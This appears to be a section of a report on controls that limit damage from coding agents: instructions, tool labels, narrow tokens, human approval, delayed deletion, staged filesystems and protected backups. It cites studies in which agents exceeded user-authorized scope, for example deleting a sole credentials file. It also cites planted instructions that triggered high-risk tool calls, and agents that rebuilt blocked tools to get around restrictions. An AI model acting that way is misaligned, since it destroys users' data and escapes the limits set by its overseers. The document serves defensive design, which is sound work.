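The shop's expected loss can fall if its agent makes fewer wrong attempts, if fewer of those take effect, if each effect does less damage, or if the shop repairs more of the damage. The risk model combined damage and recovery into one average loss, but this section separates them because different controls change each one.

When controls act on different parts of the risk, their effects multiply. If the database blocks nine in ten attempted wrong deletions, and backups restore the data after nine in ten of the rest, only one attempt in 100 causes a permanent loss. This assumes the controls fail independently, which they don't if one token can delete both the database and its backups.

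### Instructions, labels and hidden tools

Written instructions take little effort to add, and they can reduce attempts a good deal. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved, and recorded whether they did more than the user had authorized. In one task, the agent must tidy a folder containing two junk files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some production credentials. Each task came in two versions, identical except that one stated what the user had consented to. On matched tasks, Claude Code went beyond its scope in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. Other models showed similar gaps. The benchmark counts completed actions, but only the wording differed between the versions, so the gap must come from what the agents tried to do.

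Qu and colleagues see this partly as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent given a list of permitted actions may follow the list instead of working out what the user would object to. For the shop, this means an instruction protects mainly what its writer thought of. The instruction can also drop out of the model's context in a long session.

Labels on tools also inform the agent without enforcing anything. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran eight models on the 544 scenarios that Yang and colleagues had built. They added a label such as "administer, cost 8/10" to each tool's description. The labels reduced premature use of high-privilege tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved it. Labels in the same format about response times had no such effect.

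On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the use of high-privilege tools. Agents tried lower-privilege tools first, then switched to a high-privilege one when those failed. Labels worked better with an instruction to prefer low privileges. In the best case, the share of scenarios that an agent completed without a high-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

A harness can also hide a dangerous tool until the agent needs it. Iyer and Babu (2026) tested such a system in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. For example, it offers the email-sending tool only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. They planted malicious instructions in 80 tasks and ran the tasks on seven models. The planted instructions led to high-risk calls in 25% of trials when the harness offered whichever tool would move the task forward, and in none when it also required authorization. The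 agents still completed every task that legitimately needed a high-risk tool, although the models processed about 17% more text.

All seven models had a rate of exactly 25% because Iyer and Babu built a quarter of the tasks so that the simpler harness would offer the dangerous tool too early. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often real attacks succeed. The zero also follows from the design, since a model can't call a tool that the harness won't accept. The findings about how the system fails are more useful. With one parameter set too low, it blocked half of the tasks that needed authorization, and its protection disappears if an attacker's text can forge the confirmation.

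*SkillScope* (2026) applies a similar idea to skills, which are packages that extend what an agent can do. It takes excessive actions out of a skill's default steps but keeps them available for tasks that need them. In its tests, over-privileged actions fell from 279 to 31, and the agents still completed all 249 tasks. Deleting the actions outright made the skills substantially less useful.

### Read-only defaults and short-lived tokens

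Under a read-only default, the agent's ordinary login can inspect systems but can't change them. The agent may still issue a wrong write command, but the database rejects it. To make a change, the agent must request a separate permission. Jarmak recommends limiting that permission to one named operation on one target, such as applying a single reviewed migration, and letting it expire after the call.

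A command-line program for managing a cloud account can usually both list servers and delete them, so blocking the whole program also blocks harmless reads. Allowing the program but telling the agent not to use the delete option still leaves deletion possible. Jarmak therefore recommends separating reads from writes in the service's own permissions, although this does not reduce the risk of leaks.

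Some services already issue suitable tokens. In their proposal for temporary grants, Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub can give an app a token that expires after an hour and covers only named repositories and permissions. They suggest shorter periods for stronger powers, for example 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

An expiry time protects against forgotten tokens and might have saved PocketOS, but it can't stop a mistake made while a token is still valid. Limiting the operations a token allows, or the targets it can reach, can stop such a mistake.

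Short-lived tokens also need a service to issue them, and the agent can't make changes when that service is down. Revoking a token early may not take effect immediately, because other systems can keep a cached copy and requests already in progress may finish. Parkinson and colleagues add that a leak can happen in seconds, so they would forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one.

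### Working out what each task needs

Narrow tokens are useful only if someone can tell which permissions a task requires. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a small language model could identify those permissions from a written description of the task. The model chose among 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan added up the permissions it chose, giving riskier ones more weight, and compared the total with the total for all 15.

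Limits based on a worker's department removed 27.9% of this exposure. Adding the model's predictions raised that to 84.4%, but 21 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. In practice, those tasks would fail or need someone to step in. The 84.4% also somewhat overstates the benefit, because it includes permissions that the system removed by mistake.

A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at the same settings. Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that at least 90% of the permissions it grants are necessary. None of the settings tested met both conditions.

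Noyan also tried rules that forbid dangerous combinations of permissions, but they added no measurable benefit to the small model's predictions. When Noyan assumed that an attacker had bypassed the model, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

These results describe what an agent could reach. No agent carried out the tasks, so the results don't show how many harmful effects the system would have prevented. An attacker who can alter the task description can also influence the prediction.

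### Human approval

A reviewer acts after the agent issues a command but before it takes effect, so approval mainly lowers the share of attempts that take effect. The size of the reduction depends on whether the reviewer reads the request. Jarmak suggests asking for fewer, larger decisions. A reviewer might approve a deployment plan that covers a fixed series of steps on one service, while deletions and changes to access policy each need their own approval. A request to "continue" is of little use because it includes neither the action nor its target.

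The review also has to control the action. If a reviewer's rejection is logged but the agent can still run the command, the review doesn't protect the shop.

Approval may also reduce attempts if the agent can tell that someone will review its work. Qu and colleagues found that OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing, went beyond its scope in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The more permissive Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across harnesses. These products also differ in their prompts and tools, so asking first may explain only part of the difference.

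### Separate production accounts

If the agent works in an account that contains only test systems and has no credentials that open the production account, its mistakes damage data that the shop can regenerate. A wrong command may still take effect, so this separation mainly reduces the damage per effect. In the reconstruction of the SaaStr deletion, for example, giving the agents a temporary database protected the live records.

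Separation means paying for and maintaining two sets of systems, which may cost only a few dollars a month for a small project like Grigorev's. The larger drawback is often that an agent without production access may be unable to diagnose faults that appear only with real data or traffic. Separation fails if a production password is stored in a project file, or if a pipeline automatically releases whatever the agent writes.

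### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the storage service hides deleted data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. The shop's website may still go down, but the owner can restore the data if someone notices before the period ends. The delay has to cover every way of deleting data, and Railway's did not when PocketOS lost its data.

With delayed deletion, the shop has to pay to store data it no longer wants, and it may need another way to erase personal information promptly when a customer asks. It doesn't help with overwritten data unless the service also keeps old versions. It also doesn't protect against an agent that can shorten the waiting period or permanently remove deleted items before it ends.

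### Staged changes to files

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent works as usual and sees its own edits, but it can't commit them to the real files. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes and either commits or discards them.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files.

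To test this, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed ten and asked the user before going ahead in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these, a supposed code formatter had deleted two documents and rewritten two source files, and the agent restored the previous snapshot before reading the script.

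In the other three tasks, the agent treated the damage as a normal part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The real files were still safe because the user hadn't committed anything, but now only the user's review could prevent a loss.

The protection interfered little with routine work. Across 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced how often it had to ask the user from 0.9 to 0.4 times per task. In a test on the Linux source code, committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

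The weak point is the final review. The projects with hidden damage had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. No human reviewers took part. In a session that changes 400 files, a user might approve the whole list as readily as people approve permission prompts. YoloFS also covers only files. It can't hold back a command sent to a remote database, so it wouldn't protect the shop's customer table from a bad migration. Zhong and colleagues think the same approach could work for other systems, but they haven't built those versions.

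### Backups under separate credentials

Jarmak's rule for backups is that no credential available to the agent should allow it to delete, rewrite or replace them, or shorten how long the shop keeps them. The restriction on shortening retention is easy to overlook. An agent that can't delete a backup may still be able to cut its retention period from 30 days to one, and the backup system will then delete it early.

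The agent can still check that backups are working. Jarmak suggests a read-only monitoring page that shows the time of the latest backup and the results of recent test restores. Changing the backup policy should require a separate administrator account that the agent can't reach, even through its usual process for requesting more access.

Keeping backups under separate credentials requires some extra storage and administration, and it may slow a restore because the agent can't perform it alone. It also doesn't remove the usual limits of backups. If corruption goes unnoticed for long enough, every remaining copy may contain it.

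No controlled experiments have tested this practice. Jarmak relies mainly on incident reports, and the PocketOS case shows the mechanism clearly. An experiment seems less necessary here than for instructions or approval, because whether a login can delete a backup doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

### Testing a boundary in both directions

A team can test such a boundary directly, and Jarmak recommends checking what it allows as well as what it blocks. The table applies Jarmak's three checks to the shop, where the agent ordinarily uses a read-only login and can request an escalated one to add the phone-number field.

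| Login | Action to try | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Add a column to a dummy production table | The database refuses |
| Escalated | Add the phone-number column | The database carries it out |
| Escalated | Drop a dummy production table or delete a test backup | The database or backup service refuses |

A login that refused everything would pass the first check, and the shop might discover only during an outage that nobody could apply a fix. The second check rules this out. The third check catches an escalated login that can do its job but also much more.

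The shop would probably fail the third check, because in PostgreSQL a login that can add the phone-number column can also drop the customer table. The shop could set up a small service that accepts only reviewed migrations and runs them on the database with its own login. The agent would then have a credential for that service but not for the database.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough version of these checks. Before each run of a coding agent, the researchers' software tried the forbidden operations directly, tried to get around the restrictions, and confirmed that permitted operations still worked. If a required check failed, they discarded the run and started again in a fresh environment.

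Jarmak advises repeating the checks after any change to a role, a permission, a tool or the way one service delegates to another. A passing result applies only to the configuration tested. If the shop later connects a reporting tool that has its own production password, the agent may be able to make the same change through that tool, even though the database still blocks writes from the agent's unchanged login.

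### What narrow access costs

Broad access is popular because an agent that can read the logs, restart a service and change the database can fix a fault from start to finish, while one with narrow access may have to wait for a person at every step. It also means nobody has to predict what the next task will require. Over-granting is common in systems without agents as well. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs for building and testing code) that found 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

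Davidovich and colleagues provide the best measurements of the drawbacks of narrower access. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with almost no restrictions and then under stricter policies. The strictest policy removed administrator rights, made most of the filesystem read-only and limited network access to a fixed list of sites. The agents weren't told about these restrictions and found out only when a command failed.

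The strictest policy lowered every agent's success rate, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and raised the average cost per task by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell 18 points with the smallest increase in cost. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade.

On the 82 tasks that were still possible, the agents rarely gave up early. More of them ran out of time or submitted a wrong solution. In two tasks the researchers examined closely, nearly all of the added cost came from workarounds, such as rebuilding blocked tools from source code. These workarounds stayed within the rules, but an agent that keeps looking for another route is more likely to find a forgotten password. About a third of the runs with usable records included at least one refusal, so a policy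 this strict could plausibly change how often agents attempt something harmful. The study didn't measure this effect or how much harm the restrictions prevented.

The restrictions reduced success much more on some tasks than on others. For 50 tasks, the benchmark's reference solution still worked under the strictest policy, and the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For 32 others, the reference solution failed and the researchers had to write a new one. Success on those fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A team can therefore estimate the effect of proposed restrictions in advance by replaying a sample of past work under them.

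If the shop replayed its past migrations, it would probably find that almost none needed to delete a backup, so blocking backup deletion would cause almost no failures. It would probably also find that many needed to read production settings, so blocking those reads would cause frequent failures.

Sometimes the platform doesn't offer the restriction a team wants. Jarmak cites the developer who reported the nine-second deletion and asked how to tell destructive requests from legitimate ones sent through the same interface. The developer had found no satisfactory answer except having a person approve every call. As alternatives, Jarmak suggests a service in front of the platform that accepts only certain requests, or an isolated environment where damage doesn't matter. Both take work to build, and a small team may reasonably decide to have a person approve the destructive step instead.

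### Controls and the quantities they change

The entries below are judgments based on how each control works and on the evidence above. A dash means little or no direct change.

| Control | Attempts | Share that take effect | Damage per effect | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Fewer | – | – | – |
| Privilege labels on tools | Possibly fewer | – | Lower if the agent picks a weaker tool | – |
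| Hiding high-risk tools | Fewer | – | – | – |
| Read-only default | Little change, unless it blocks ordinary work | Lower for writes | – | – |
| Short-lived token for one operation and target | Little change, unless it blocks ordinary work | Lower | Limited to the named target | – |
| Human approval | Possibly fewer if the agent expects a review | Lower if reviewers read requests | – | – |
| Separate production accounts | Uncertain | Lower for production | Lower | – |
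| Delayed deletion | – | – | – | Higher until the waiting period ends |
| Staged file changes | – | Lower for real files | – | Higher until the user commits |
| Backups under separate credentials | – | – | – | Higher, except for leaks and recent work |
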